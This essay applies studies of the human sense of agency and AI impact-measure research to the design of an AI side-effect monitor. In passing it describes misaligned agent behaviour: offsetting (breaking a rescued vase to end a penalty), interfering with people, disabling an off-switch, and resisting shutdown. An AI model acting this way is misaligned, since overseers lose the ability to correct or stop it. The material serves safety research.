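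Awareness may come later than correction. In a 1991 experiment by Castiello and colleagues, people's hands began to adjust to a target's jump about 300 milliseconds before they became aware of it. Often, though, people never become aware of the change. *Altered visual feedback from an embodied avatar unconsciously influences movement amplitude* reports that only 3 of 27 participants suspected any change to the arm movements of their virtual body, although their muscles had adjusted to it. People do notice larger deviations. For people walking in virtual reality, *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories* puts the average threshold for noticing at 14.7 degrees, and at 30 degrees the walkers accepted only 6% of the movements as their own.

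Kloss and Kunde (2026) compared noticed and unnoticed corrections at similar levels of distortion in *Agents' awareness of visuo-motor incongruency determines changes in haptic sensitivity*. Participants drew circles with a hidden pen to move a dot around a screen. Partway through, the computer made the dot travel further than the pen. With a 50% increase, the hand has to draw a circle with two-thirds the radius to keep the dot on course. Participants drew smaller circles even in trials where they noticed nothing. When they did notice, they also became better at detecting a faint vibration on the moving hand. This suggests that people attend more closely to their bodies only once they know something is wrong.

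People may still have information about errors they don't notice, and a confidence rating can reveal it when a yes-or-no report does not. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations* (Pereira, Skiba and colleagues, 2021), 31 people steered a cursor with a joystick, said whether the computer had deflected it, and rated their confidence. They missed about a third of the deflections but corrected for them anyway. When they said there had been no deflection, their confidence fell as the cursor's largest error grew. On one measure, where 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the answer, they scored 0.96 for "no" answers and 0.99 for "yes" answers.

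If a machine's low-level controller corrected deviations by itself, a monitor that checked only the finished action would probably miss what caused them.

### Movements that never happened

Some people who are paralysed on one side after a stroke deny it, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. They may insist that they have just raised the paralysed arm when asked to do so. One explanation is that the awareness of moving comes from the forward model's prediction, not from the sensations that follow. *Modulation of Motor Awareness*, a brain-stimulation study, traces this proposal to Blakemore and colleagues. On this account, a patient who can still intend a movement can still predict it, and experiences only the predicted movement if the brain fails to register the missing sensations.

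Healthy people also rely on prediction in this way. The same study describes an experiment in which Haggard and Magno applied a magnetic pulse to the brain's main motor area, which delayed a hand movement considerably but had little effect on when participants thought they had moved. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a 2006 experiment in which Gandevia and colleagues blocked sensation from the arm with anaesthetic. Participants could still sense its position, using information from their motor commands.

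In *Body ownership increases the interference between observed and executed movements*, people tried to draw straight lines while a virtual body drew ellipses, and their real hands drew ellipses too. Afterwards they told the experimenters informally that they had drawn lines as instructed. They misjudged their own movement even though they knew the virtual body was not moving as it should.

Two studies support the explanation more directly. Berti and colleagues (2005) linked patients' denial of their paralysis to damage in premotor areas, which help plan movements. Fotopoulou and colleagues (2008) showed patients a false hand in place of their own. Those who denied their paralysis were more likely to miss that the hand had stayed still when they had intended to move it. Prediction alone doesn't explain why such patients keep denying the paralysis after someone points to the motionless arm.

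A monitor that filled gaps in its observations with its own predictions would presumably miss failed actions and might record a deletion that never happened.

### Actions that seem to be someone else's

People with delusions of control, a common symptom of schizophrenia, believe that another agent directs their movements. *What makes us conscious of our own agency?* (Carruthers, 2014) quotes a patient who said of an arm movement, "I could feel God guiding me". On the comparator model, the patient's brain fails to register a match between predicted and actual sensation. The patient moves as intended but doesn't feel that they caused the movement, and looks for another cause.

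If poor prediction is responsible, patients should attenuate their own touch less. The analysis by Valè and colleagues supports this. The attenuation factor was 1.37 in people with schizophrenia and 1.71 in a comparison group, so a self-made force felt 27% weaker to the patients and 41% weaker to the comparison group. The groups were small, and the 95% interval for the difference only just excluded zero (0.007 to 0.649). The study also covered schizophrenia in general rather than delusions of control in particular. *Deficits in sensory prediction are related to delusional ideation in healthy individuals* found a similar relation in 28 people without the illness, using the same kind of force-matching task.

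Even if the deficit is real, it explains only part of the delusion. It could account for the feeling that "I did not do this", but something else must explain the conclusion that God did.

This suggests that an AI agent with an unreliable forward model could make the same mistake and miss its own side effects by attributing them to other programs.

### Distortions that come to seem normal

A forward model that learns from its errors will eventually predict any regular distortion. Yano, Hayashi and colleagues (2020) describe this mathematically in *Statistical Learning Model of the Sense of Agency*. They treat the sense of agency as the likelihood of the observed result under the person's current prediction, and assume the person updates that prediction after each observation.

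A simplified version of their model shows what happens with a constant delay. Suppose someone expects a square on a screen to jump as soon as they press a button, but it always jumps 300 milliseconds late. If the initial expectation carries as much weight as one observation, then after *n* presses the person expects a delay of 300*n*/(*n* + 1) milliseconds, and the remaining error is

*e* = 300/(*n* + 1).

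Let the sense of agency be exp(−*e*²/2σ²), where *e* is the prediction error and σ, the person's tolerance for error, is 100 milliseconds. It equals 1 when the prediction matches perfectly. On the first press it is 0.01, and after one observation it is 0.32. After nine observations it is 0.96, so the person now feels responsible for the jump even though the square still jumps late.

In the experiment, participants pressed a button after a beep, saw a moving square jump after varying delays, and said whether they felt they had caused it. Their answers shifted gradually. A Bayesian rule, which weighs each observation against what the person already believes, described the shift better than a rule that moves the prediction a small step at a time. Because the delays varied, the experiment doesn't show that people would fully adapt to a constant delay. The electric fish provide stronger evidence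 of full adaptation, since their brains cancelled a stimulus that always followed the command.

People can adapt to a distortion they have not noticed. Kloss and Kunde found that after a trial in which the dot had travelled too far, participants began the next trial by drawing smaller circles, even when they had missed the distortion and the dot now moved normally. Irregular errors can also make detection worse. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* reports that after practising with a randomly disturbed cursor, people accepted larger errors as their own. The study connects this with the denial of paralysis, since a brain used to unreliable feedback may stop treating a mismatch as important.

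False information about an action may also change what people expect from it. Kumar, Manjaly and Miyapuram (2014), in *Feedback about action performed can alter the sense of self-agency*, taught 15 people that each of two keys produced its own tone. In the test, a tick or a cross appeared after each key press, supposedly to show whether it had been correct, and then a tone sounded. After truthful feedback, participants' average rating of whether they had produced the tone was 0.81 out of 1 if it matched the key and 0.18 if it did not. After false feedback, the average was 0.28 if the tone matched and 0.68 if it did not. A cross after a correct press apparently convinced people that they had pressed the other key, so they expected the other tone.

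Kumar and colleagues conclude that the feedback recalibrated the prediction. The participants could also have reasoned their way to the answer, which would change their judgement of agency without changing the feeling of agency. When a second group repeated the experiment, two people doubted the feedback. After a false cross or tick, they still gave the matching tone 0.75 but the wrong tone 0.65, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

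Presumably, a monitor that kept retraining its forward model would first miss the damage that occurs most regularly, such as the extra 4 GB in the disk example.

### Does the comparator explain the sense of agency?

These failures show what can go wrong if people compare predictions with sensations, but they don't establish that this comparison produces the sense of agency. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen criticized that claim in 2008. Carruthers attributes to them and other critics an objection called the occasionality problem. The objection is that a broken comparator should make people with delusions of control disown all of their actions, but they disown only some.

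One reply is that the comparator fails only now and then. Carruthers finds this unconvincing because nobody has independent evidence of intermittent failure. He proposes instead that the comparator's output often stays unconscious. People rarely notice that they are the ones tying their shoes, so they wouldn't notice if the sense of agency were missing. Only when they expect to feel it do they find its absence strange and explain it with a delusion. This rescues the model, but predicting which actions a patient will disown now requires knowing when people expect to feel in control, which the comparator doesn't explain.

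Synofzik and colleagues instead argued that several processes contribute to agency, much as in the account Moore describes. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) go further and remove the forward model altogether. In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, they propose that people feel in control when the result matches their goal. In the terms of the disk example, people compare intention with observation.

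Goals and predictions usually coincide, because people choose actions they expect to work. To separate them, Schreiner and colleagues had participants aim quick pen strokes at a target on a screen. A cloak hid the arm, and the cursor was invisible. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the computer sometimes showed the wrong colour. Participants rated how responsible they felt for the colour, from 0 to 100. The two accounts predict different ratings after a near miss:

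| Stroke | Colour shown | Agency if predictions matter | Agency if goals matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Green | High | High |
| Hit | Red | Low | Low |
| Near miss | Green | Low | High |
| Near miss | Red | High | Low |

The ratings followed the goals. Green made people feel responsible and red did not, with little sign that the accuracy of the stroke mattered. In each of two experiments, with 16 people apiece, the data favoured the goal account by a factor of more than 10¹¹⁶. Schreiner and colleagues included larger misses in the second experiment, in case the forward model had been too coarse to register small ones, and the result held. A separate test found strong evidence that distance from the target had no additional effect on the ratings.

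Factors this large show that colour predicted the ratings far better than accuracy did, but they don't rule out that the brain made a prediction. Participants missed the target in 69% of movements in the first experiment and 76% in the second, and nobody asked them whether they knew they had missed. If an error arose in the muscles, after the brain had copied the command, the forward model would have predicted a hit. A false green would then have matched the prediction as well as the goal. Schreiner and colleagues reply that a prediction too poor to reveal a clear miss could hardly inform anyone's sense of control. That is a fair objection to the comparator as an explanation of agency, but it doesn't settle whether a prediction is involved when people can tell that they have missed.

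Green was also a good outcome, and people tend to take credit for good outcomes. Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate this bias from the effect of a goal. Other studies they cite show the same tendency to judge control by success. Typists accept blame for errors that a computer secretly inserted and take credit for words it secretly corrected. People steering a dot with keys feel more in control when the computer blocks their wrong moves, even though they actually have less control.

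An earlier experiment by Sato and Yasuda supports a role for both comparisons. Participants pressed keys that produced particular tones. They felt less agency when they pressed the wrong key, and also when that key produced a tone it did not normally produce. Sato and Yasuda excluded errors that participants did not notice, which Schreiner and colleagues argue were the most informative cases. A person who presses the wrong key but hears the intended tone may not notice the error because the goal has been met.

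This suggests that a machine monitor would miss such errors if it treated reaching the goal as proof that the action had gone as planned.

### A comparator without a separate forecast

*An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (Lukitsch, 2025) defends a revised comparator. In Lukitsch's version, the prediction is itself the command, so no separate module predicts the command's effects. The brain predicts that the hand will be at the cup, and the body moves to make this true. The sense of agency comes from reducing prediction errors over time, not from a single match at the end. Driving on an icy road can therefore increase the sense of agency, as the driver keeps overcoming new errors.

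This version has an answer to the occasionality problem. Lukitsch draws on a theory by Fletcher and Frith in which the brain weights each error by how reliable it seems. In delusions, it gives too much weight to errors it should ignore. It then revises a prediction that was correct, which makes the next prediction worse and produces more error. Eventually the person adopts a strange belief to explain the persistent errors. The fault can affect some predictions but not others, which would explain why only some thoughts or actions feel alien.

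The account also covers thoughts that pop into the mind. The classical comparator implies that an unpredicted thought should feel like someone else's, yet most such thoughts don't. Lukitsch argues that a thought feels inserted only when the prediction error persists, not when the mind quickly absorbs it.

The argument is mainly conceptual. Lukitsch knows of no study that has found a shared neural basis for the sense of agency in thought and in movement. The argument may also be hard to test against the goal account. If the prediction that drives a movement is also the goal, then a false green light matches both the prediction and the goal, and the ratings that Schreiner and colleagues collected would fit either theory. An artificial agent can avoid this ambiguity because its designers can store the goal and the prediction separately and compare each with the result.

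## How can an agent tell its own effects from changes that would have happened anyway?

The comparator in an animal's nervous system attributes predicted sensations to the animal itself (reafference) and the rest to something else (exafference). This works well for a fly in a gusty wind, because the fly can predict its own turns much better than it can predict the gusts.

A side-effect monitor has to interpret a mismatch differently, because it looks for changes that the agent caused but did not foresee, and the biological rule attributes those changes to something else. In the disk example, the agent predicted that it would free 10 GB and observed that 14 GB had been freed. If it followed the biological rule, it would conclude that another program had freed the other 4 GB, even if its own deletion had removed a colleague's files.

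The biological comparator itself seems to make this mistake. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, recall an observation by the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. The world seems to stay still when people move their eyes with the eye muscles, but it seems to move when they press gently on an eye with a finger. People cause the eye movement in both cases, but the brain apparently predicts the result only when the eye muscles produce the movement.

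Reversing the rule would instead make the agent count other programs' changes as its own, so it needs to estimate what would have happened if it had not acted.

### Doing nothing as a reference

Wilkins and Stathis begin with the problem that an agent learning a forward model has to predict its own effects, but only ever observes them mixed with everything else. One approach is to train the agent where little else happens. They describe a 2010 experiment in which a two-legged robot learned its forward model on a flat surface and later used the prediction errors to steady itself on slopes. But the training environment determined which effects the model attributed to the robot, and because gravity acted on the flat surface too, those included the effects of gravity. The robot would fail to stabilise itself on Mars, where gravity is weaker.

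Wilkins and Stathis instead have the agent model outside changes explicitly. Any remaining error is then a fault in the model, which training should reduce, and not evidence of an outside cause. To separate the two kinds of change, the agent compares acting with the null action ∅, which means doing nothing. If X′(*a*) is what the agent would observe next after taking action *a*, the average effect of the action is

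δ(*a*) = E[X′(*a*)] − E[X′(∅)],

where E stands for the average over all situations. Medical researchers estimate the same quantity in a drug trial, with *a* as giving the drug and ∅ as withholding it.

An average can be useless if the effect depends on the situation. Suppose an agent tries to step into the next square, which is free 70% of the time. The average effect is a move of 0.7 squares, which never happens. Wilkins and Stathis therefore mostly use a version that depends on the current observation *x*:

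δ(*a* | *x*) = E[X′(*a*) | *x*] − E[X′(∅) | *x*].

This gives one square if the agent sees that the next square is free, and zero if it sees something in the way.

Because both outcomes start from the same observation, the calculation is a *difference in differences*: the change with the action minus the change without it. Suppose the disk had 20 GB free before the deletion and has 34 GB free afterwards. Another program clears its logs at about this time, so the agent forecasts that the disk would have had 23 GB free under the null action. The agent's own effect is then

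(34 − 20) − (23 − 20) = 14 − 3 = 11 GB.

The agent predicted that its deletion would free 10 GB, so after subtracting the 3 GB it expected the log program to clear, it has 1 GB to explain instead of 4 GB. Wilkins and Stathis did not test the method for finding side effects, so this use of it is an extrapolation. The deletion may have removed something unexpected, or the log program may have cleared 4 GB that night instead of 3 GB. If the program's clean-ups normally vary by a gigabyte or two, the extra gigabyte is very weak evidence of a side effect.

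Comparing the outcome with that of the null action also reveals side effects that the agent foresaw, such as users having to log in again, which produced no prediction error. Those users would have stayed logged in without the deletion, so the deletion caused the new logins.

### Training a model to separate the effects

Wilkins and Stathis train a neural network *f*(*x*, *a*) to predict how the observation will change. At each step, their algorithm does the following:

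1. It takes an action *a* and records the actual change, *x*′ − *x*.
2. It estimates the outside change as *f*(*x*, ∅).
3. It estimates the agent's own effect as *f*(*x*, *a*) − *f*(*x*, ∅).
4. It adds the two estimates, compares the sum with the actual change, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error.

In the sum, *f*(*x*, ∅) cancels and leaves *f*(*x*, *a*), so a step on which the agent acts trains only the prediction for that action. The network has to learn what happens under the null action from steps on which the agent did nothing, and extrapolate to other situations. An agent that always acts has no data for learning this reference prediction. In the disk example, the agent would need records from evenings when it left the cache alone.

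An algorithm that uses a neural network to separate an agent's effects from other changes was tested in three simulated environments. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right or leaving it alone. The network separated the effects of the push from those of gravity and earlier motion. In Freeway, an Atari game, the agent moves a chicken across a road and receives only screen images. The network classified changes around the chicken as the agent's effects and the cars' movement as external, without being given the chicken's location in the image.

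The third environment, Artificial Ape, imitates an experiment in which researchers put an ape on a rotating platform and recorded from neurons involved in balance. The simulated agent can turn its view left or right while its platform also turns at random. When the two rotations went in opposite directions, they largely cancelled in the image, but the network still recovered both. The platform's colour helped by indicating which way it would turn next, whereas an agent on a server seldom has such a clear cue to what other programs will do.

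The paper presents these results as graphs and images, without scores, so they demonstrate the separation but don't measure its precision. They also cover only an action's effect on the next observation. For later effects, Wilkins and Stathis suggest comparing the outcomes after a series of null actions, but leave this to future work.

### What the estimate assumes

The method depends on several assumptions. The most important for side effects is *parallel trends*, meaning that the outside change would be the same whether or not the agent acted. It also assumes that there are no hidden confounders, which are unobserved factors that influence both the agent's choice of action and the result.

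A low-space alarm could be a hidden confounder if it starts both the agent and the log program but the agent doesn't observe it. Suppose the disk gains 13 GB of free space on days when the agent deletes the cache and none on days when it does nothing. From this comparison, the agent would conclude that it freed all 13 GB, although the log program would have freed 3 GB without it. The agent could avoid this error by observing the alarm, or by choosing at random when to delete the cache, as in a clinical trial.

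Wilkins and Stathis rule out hidden confounders by assuming that the agent chooses its actions only from what it currently observes. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for an agent whose beliefs come from earlier observations, unless the model includes those observations. Many software agents remember earlier steps, so the assumption needs to be checked for them.

The parallel trends assumption fails if the agent's deletion itself triggered the log program. Suppose the agent reads in the system records that the log program cleared 3 GB and assumes this would have happened anyway. It subtracts 3 GB as before and gets 11 GB. But nothing would have changed without the deletion, so the true effect is 14 GB. The agent has wrongly excluded 3 GB of its own effect, which leaves it only 1 GB to explain instead of 4 GB.

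| What happened | Space freed without the deletion | True effect on free space | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log program ran on schedule | 3 GB | 11 GB | 11 GB |
| The deletion set off the log program | 0 GB | 14 GB | 11 GB |
| The deletion made so much room that the log program didn't run | 3 GB | 11 GB | 11 GB |

The formula for δ would give the right answer in the second case if the agent knew that the null action would have freed nothing. The mistake comes from how the agent estimated that term. In the last case, the estimate is correct, but the agent deleted 14 GB of files, 4 GB more than it meant to, while 3 GB of logs stayed on the disk. The agent could detect this only by comparing the files themselves, not just their total size.

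### Separating the agent's effect from luck

Even a perfect forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing is an average over possible outcomes. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give the example of an agent in a room with a vase, where there is a 10% chance that a person will walk in and knock the vase over. The agent should not get in the person's way if this happens, and should not break the vase itself if it doesn't.

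The expected number of broken vases under the null action is 0.1. The difference from this average is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 whether the person or the agent breaks the vase, so it can't show who broke it. Krakovna and colleagues want to compare the outcome with what would have happened on that particular occasion under the null action. In a simulation, researchers can do this by replaying the same random events without the agent's action, but it is unclear how to do it in the real world.

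*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure for estimating what would have happened under a different action. The agent infers the hidden circumstances from what it observed, replaces the action, and predicts the outcome under the same circumstances. Without a reliable estimate of those circumstances, the result is, according to the paper, only "conditional generation with causal language attached".

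How a method treats hidden circumstances determines which changes it attributes to the agent. *DWM* (2026) defines the world effect as the change that the model expects under the null action, and attributes the rest of the actual change to the agent's action. In the disk example, this assigns 3 GB to the world and 11 GB to the agent. If the last gigabyte came from a colleague who happened to delete some files, the method would still attribute it to the agent, along with anything else the forecast had missed.

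*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) starts from the observed outcome and shifts it by the difference that the model predicts between two actions. In one of its examples, a current has pushed something off its predicted course, and the method assumes that the drift would have been the same on another heading. Applied to the disk, the method would start with the observed 14 GB and subtract the 10 GB that the model expects from the deletion, giving 4 GB as the amount that would have become free anyway. Like the biological comparator, this attributes the unexplained gigabyte to outside causes. That may be sensible for choosing between actions, but it would hide an unforeseen effect of the deletion.

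In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use counterfactual outcomes to separate what an action achieved from environmental luck. They find that counterfactual models are easier to learn than ordinary ones when the surroundings are harder to predict than the agent's effects. A busy server probably fits this description. But the disk agent can't determine from the subtraction alone where the last gigabyte came from. It needs other evidence, such as a record of which program deleted each file.

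### Three baselines from impact measures

Researchers who wanted agents to avoid side effects had already run into the problem of choosing a reference. Many of them add an impact measure to the agent's reward, which penalises it for changing the world too much:

total reward = task reward − β × *d*(*s*, *s*′).

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is a baseline state, *d* measures how far apart they are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) used a baseline world in which the AI was never turned on. To make this a real possibility with a definite probability, they imagined sending the start signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. Later researchers have mostly used the null action and compared three baselines.

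The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Using it penalises the agent even for changes the agent did not cause, such as a clock's hands moving. This can make the agent interfere with other people, a problem called clinginess. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates the problem in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person while the agent walks to an unrelated goal. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for any change from the starting state has a reason to take it off the belt.

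The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. If a person would have eaten some sushi anyway, the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can make the agent undo its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so the penalty continues for as long as the agent keeps it whole. After collecting its reward, the agent can put the vase back on the belt so that it breaks and the penalty ends.

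*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent this. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, the baseline world also contains an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

Experiments in small grid worlds confirmed these differences. In a revised version of the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues scored agents from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the best behaviour. In the sushi restaurant, an agent without a penalty scored 0.8. Agents that tried to preserve their options relative to the starting state took the sushi and scored 0. Agents with either inaction baseline scored close to 1. In the vase test, several penalties with the inaction baseline scored 0, while all those with the stepwise baseline did well. The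 agents used a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, so the experiments did not test whether an agent could estimate these baselines.

The following table applies the baselines to the disk.

| Baseline | Reference for the disk | Space attributed to the agent | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Before the agent began | 14 GB | Includes changes with other causes |
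| Inaction | If the agent had never acted | 11 GB | Can reward undoing the task |
| Stepwise inaction | If the agent had skipped its latest action | 11 GB | Can miss delayed effects |

A monitor that only reports what it finds gives the agent no reason to interfere or to undo its own work. But it would still make attribution errors, and if designers trained the agent on the monitor's reports, the bad incentives would presumably return.

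### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent deletes a file that a colleague's job needs, then moves on to other work. When the job fails the next day, the monitor compares that outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action. The job would have failed anyway because the file was already gone, so the monitor finds no difference and does not attribute the failure to the agent.

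In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within its first two steps. If it compares disabling the switch now with waiting for one step, it finds almost no difference, because it could still disable the switch after waiting. With the discount factor they use in their experiments, this comparison gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, whereas comparing it with actually shutting down would give a penalty of 250.

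Their solution is an *inaction rollout*. The agent uses its model to predict two futures, one in which it takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. In the disk example, the job fails tomorrow only in the first future, so the agent would detect the harm before the deletion. This works only if the model includes the colleague's job. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, an agent with the stepwise baseline and rollouts achieved the best outcome in all five test environments. A version without rollouts failed the off-switch test.

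Rollouts can also mislead because they leave out the agent's later actions, as Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Any action that is safe only because of what the agent does next will therefore look dangerous. If the disk agent moved a file before copying it back, a rollout would stop after the move and count the file as lost.

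Krakovna and colleagues changed their view of the stepwise baseline because of another problem. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A rollout penalises the agent for this future damage when it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase becomes the default outcome, so the agent has no further reason to close the door. In 2020, they therefore recommended comparing with inaction from the start.

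That brings back the incentive to undo the task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest fixing this through the task reward, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase stays intact. Lindner and colleagues object that not every task has a clear final state to reward, and that an agent that keeps collecting rewards after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They propose using a causal graph to decide what the agent may undo. It should preserve the consequences of reaching its goal, such as the intact vase, but may reverse things it did only as a means, such as opening the door. This method depends on having such a graph, and they don't see an easy way to extend it to tasks without a distinct goal state.

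In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise that compares outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start of a limited period. The agent would then have a reason to close doors it opened during that period. Over longer periods, they argue, undoing old changes can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. For example, a colleague might already have filled the new disk space.

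Researchers have not settled on one baseline. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that she did not have a good answer to which was right. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, because it avoids penalising the same action repeatedly and never penalises inaction.

### When doing nothing is undefined or harmful

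All of this assumes that the agent has the option of doing nothing. Video games usually let the player press no button, and Wilkins and Stathis suggest that other agents could treat the action that takes the least energy as doing nothing. In the interview, Krakovna said that doing nothing is less well defined in the real world. For the disk agent, it could mean waiting, ending its session or handing the task back to the user. These can have different results if, for example, the session is keeping a file locked.

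In other settings, it is clear what doing nothing means, but the result would be disastrous. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that an agent compared with this baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. A monitor using this baseline would make the same mistake, both in the car and in any process that needs constant attention, such as a server's cooling system.

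Researchers differ on what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues think it should be a safe policy, and doing nothing on a motorway is not safe. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) think it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent did not cause those outcomes. The second view suits a monitor better, since a monitor has to find causes. But the coffee example shows that a disastrous default can hide real effects. Following the road would be a better baseline for the car, although someone would then have to define the equivalent for every other task.

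Chaotic environments cause a different difficulty, because small actions can change the weather or the outcome of a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter. Partly because the breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by that vote. The breakfast had an enormous effect compared with the null action, but they argue that it should count as low impact because many other small things could also have swung the election. They propose comparing the probabilities of broad outcomes instead of the exact course of events. Lindner and colleagues consider this promising, but point out that an agent able to predict its effects in great detail would still find large differences after almost any action.

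The baseline could be handing over to a person instead of doing nothing. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy that measures an agent's performance against that of an agent that always delegates to a human. This baseline was not designed for attributing side effects, but it would avoid the crash on the winding road. In the disk example, the agent would also have to predict what the user would have deleted by hand, then compare its own deletion with that.

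## What should a planning agent expect to see after each action?

Even an agent that can estimate what would have happened without it has to choose which facts to check, since a robot, for example, can't inspect a whole building after every move. Planning researchers have developed several ways to choose these facts. They call the facts an agent checks after acting its *expectations*, and a violated expectation a *discrepancy*. Most of this research is meant to help the agent reach its goal, which limits how well the methods detect side effects.

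### PLANEX and the robot Shakey

Around 1970, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute were working on Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. A program called STRIPS planned the robot's actions and gave its name to the planning notation. For each action, STRIPS needs not only the facts that the action adds and deletes but also its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out. To push a box through a door, for example, the robot must be next to the box and the door must be open.

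A second program, PLANEX, carried out the plans. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains how PLANEX handled failed actions and bad sensor data. PLANEX worked backwards from the goal to compute, for each point in the plan, a minimal set of facts that had to hold for the rest of the plan to succeed. Before every action it tested these sets, starting with the one for the end of the plan. If that set held, the task was done. Otherwise PLANEX ran the latest action whose set held, so it could skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. If no set held, STRIPS planned a way back to some point on the old plan.

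In Fikes's example, the robot has to bring three boxes together, but its model of the rooms is wrong. Box 1 is already next to box 2, a door that the model lists as open is closed, and the model doesn't include box 5. The robot bumps into box 5, backs away, takes a picture and adds the box to its model. It then discovers where box 1 is and skips the step of pushing it to box 2. When the robot reaches the closed door, STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors.

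PLANEX never checks box 5 again because nothing in the plan depends on it, so it would also have continued the plan if the robot had crushed the box.

In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) wanted to store plans in a form that distinguished each action's "important effects" from its side effects, meaning effects the plan doesn't need. Their table listed every fact an action would add, including predicted side effects, and how long each would last, but it marked only the facts that a later step relied on. PLANEX needed only the marked facts to decide whether the rest of the plan could run.

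### Five kinds of expectation

*Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) compares the kinds of expectations that researchers have used. In the table below, a plan has actions 1 to *n* and a goal *g*, and preᵢ, addᵢ and delᵢ are the preconditions, added facts and deleted facts of action *i*.

| Expectation | What the agent checks after action *i* | What the check guarantees |
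|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The effects of action *i* and the preconditions of action *i* + 1 | The next action can run, but the plan may still miss its goal |
| State | The whole state: sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ − delᵢ) ∪ addᵢ, starting from the initial state s₀ | The goal holds when the agent stops |
| Informed | All effects so far: effᵢ = (effᵢ₋₁ − delᵢ) ∪ addᵢ, starting from eff₀ = ∅ | The goal holds when the agent stops, unless it already held at the start |
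| Regression | What the rest of the plan needs: regᵢ₋₁ = (regᵢ − addᵢ) ∪ preᵢ, working back from regₙ = *g* | The rest of the plan can run and reach the goal, and no smaller set of facts would be enough |
| Goldilocks | The regression rule, working back from goldₙ = effₙ | The rest of the plan can run, even if nobody has stated the goal |

For example, a robot has to switch on two beacons, which requires a charged battery. It switches on beacon 1, drives to beacon 2, leaving tracks in the sand, and switches on beacon 2. A gate nearby is shut and plays no part in the plan. When the robot arrives at beacon 2, the five methods check different facts:

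| Fact | Immediate | State | Informed | Regression | Goldilocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is at beacon 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The battery is charged | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Beacon 1 is on | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There are tracks in the sand | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The gate is shut | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The regression column starts from the goal that both beacons are on. The last action will switch on beacon 2, so the rule removes the fact that beacon 2 is on and adds what the action needs, a robot at beacon 2 with a charged battery. If somebody has switched off beacon 1 in the meantime, the immediate check does not detect it, and the robot will finish with only one beacon on. If the robot knocked the gate open on its way, only the state check detects that.

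For quantities such as fuel, some agents carry forward a range instead of a single value. If a drive should use 5 litres and the tank holds between 40 and 42, the agent expects between 35 and 37 litres afterwards.

The guarantees also depend on the information given to the planner. In Reifsnyder and Muñoz-Avila's *Goal Reasoning with Goldilocks and Regression Expectations in Nondeterministic Domains*, a simulated agent builds a tower of ten blocks while an arsonist sets blocks on fire. Each attempt to stack a block on another is as likely to knock over the tower as to succeed. Agents with immediate or regression expectations failed nearly every time because they didn't check the blocks they had already stacked, so they knocked over their own towers without detecting it. Agents with Goldilocks expectations never failed. The planner worked from tasks without explicit goals, which probably explains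 why regression expectations lost their guarantee.

### The oil-leaking truck

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen and colleagues use a truck that leaves oil on every cell it touches, and their model includes the leak. To see what each check would do with a worse model, suppose the model has facts about oil but doesn't list oil among the effects of driving. The truck starts at cell A and has to drive through cell B to a factory at cell F.

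After the first move, the model predicts one fact and the sensors report three:

predicted = {truck at B}

observed = {truck at B, oil on A, oil on B}.

A check of the whole state flags the oil behind the truck and beneath it, but only if the agent looks for extra facts as well as missing ones. If it only confirmed that its predictions were true, it would find the truck at B and miss the oil.

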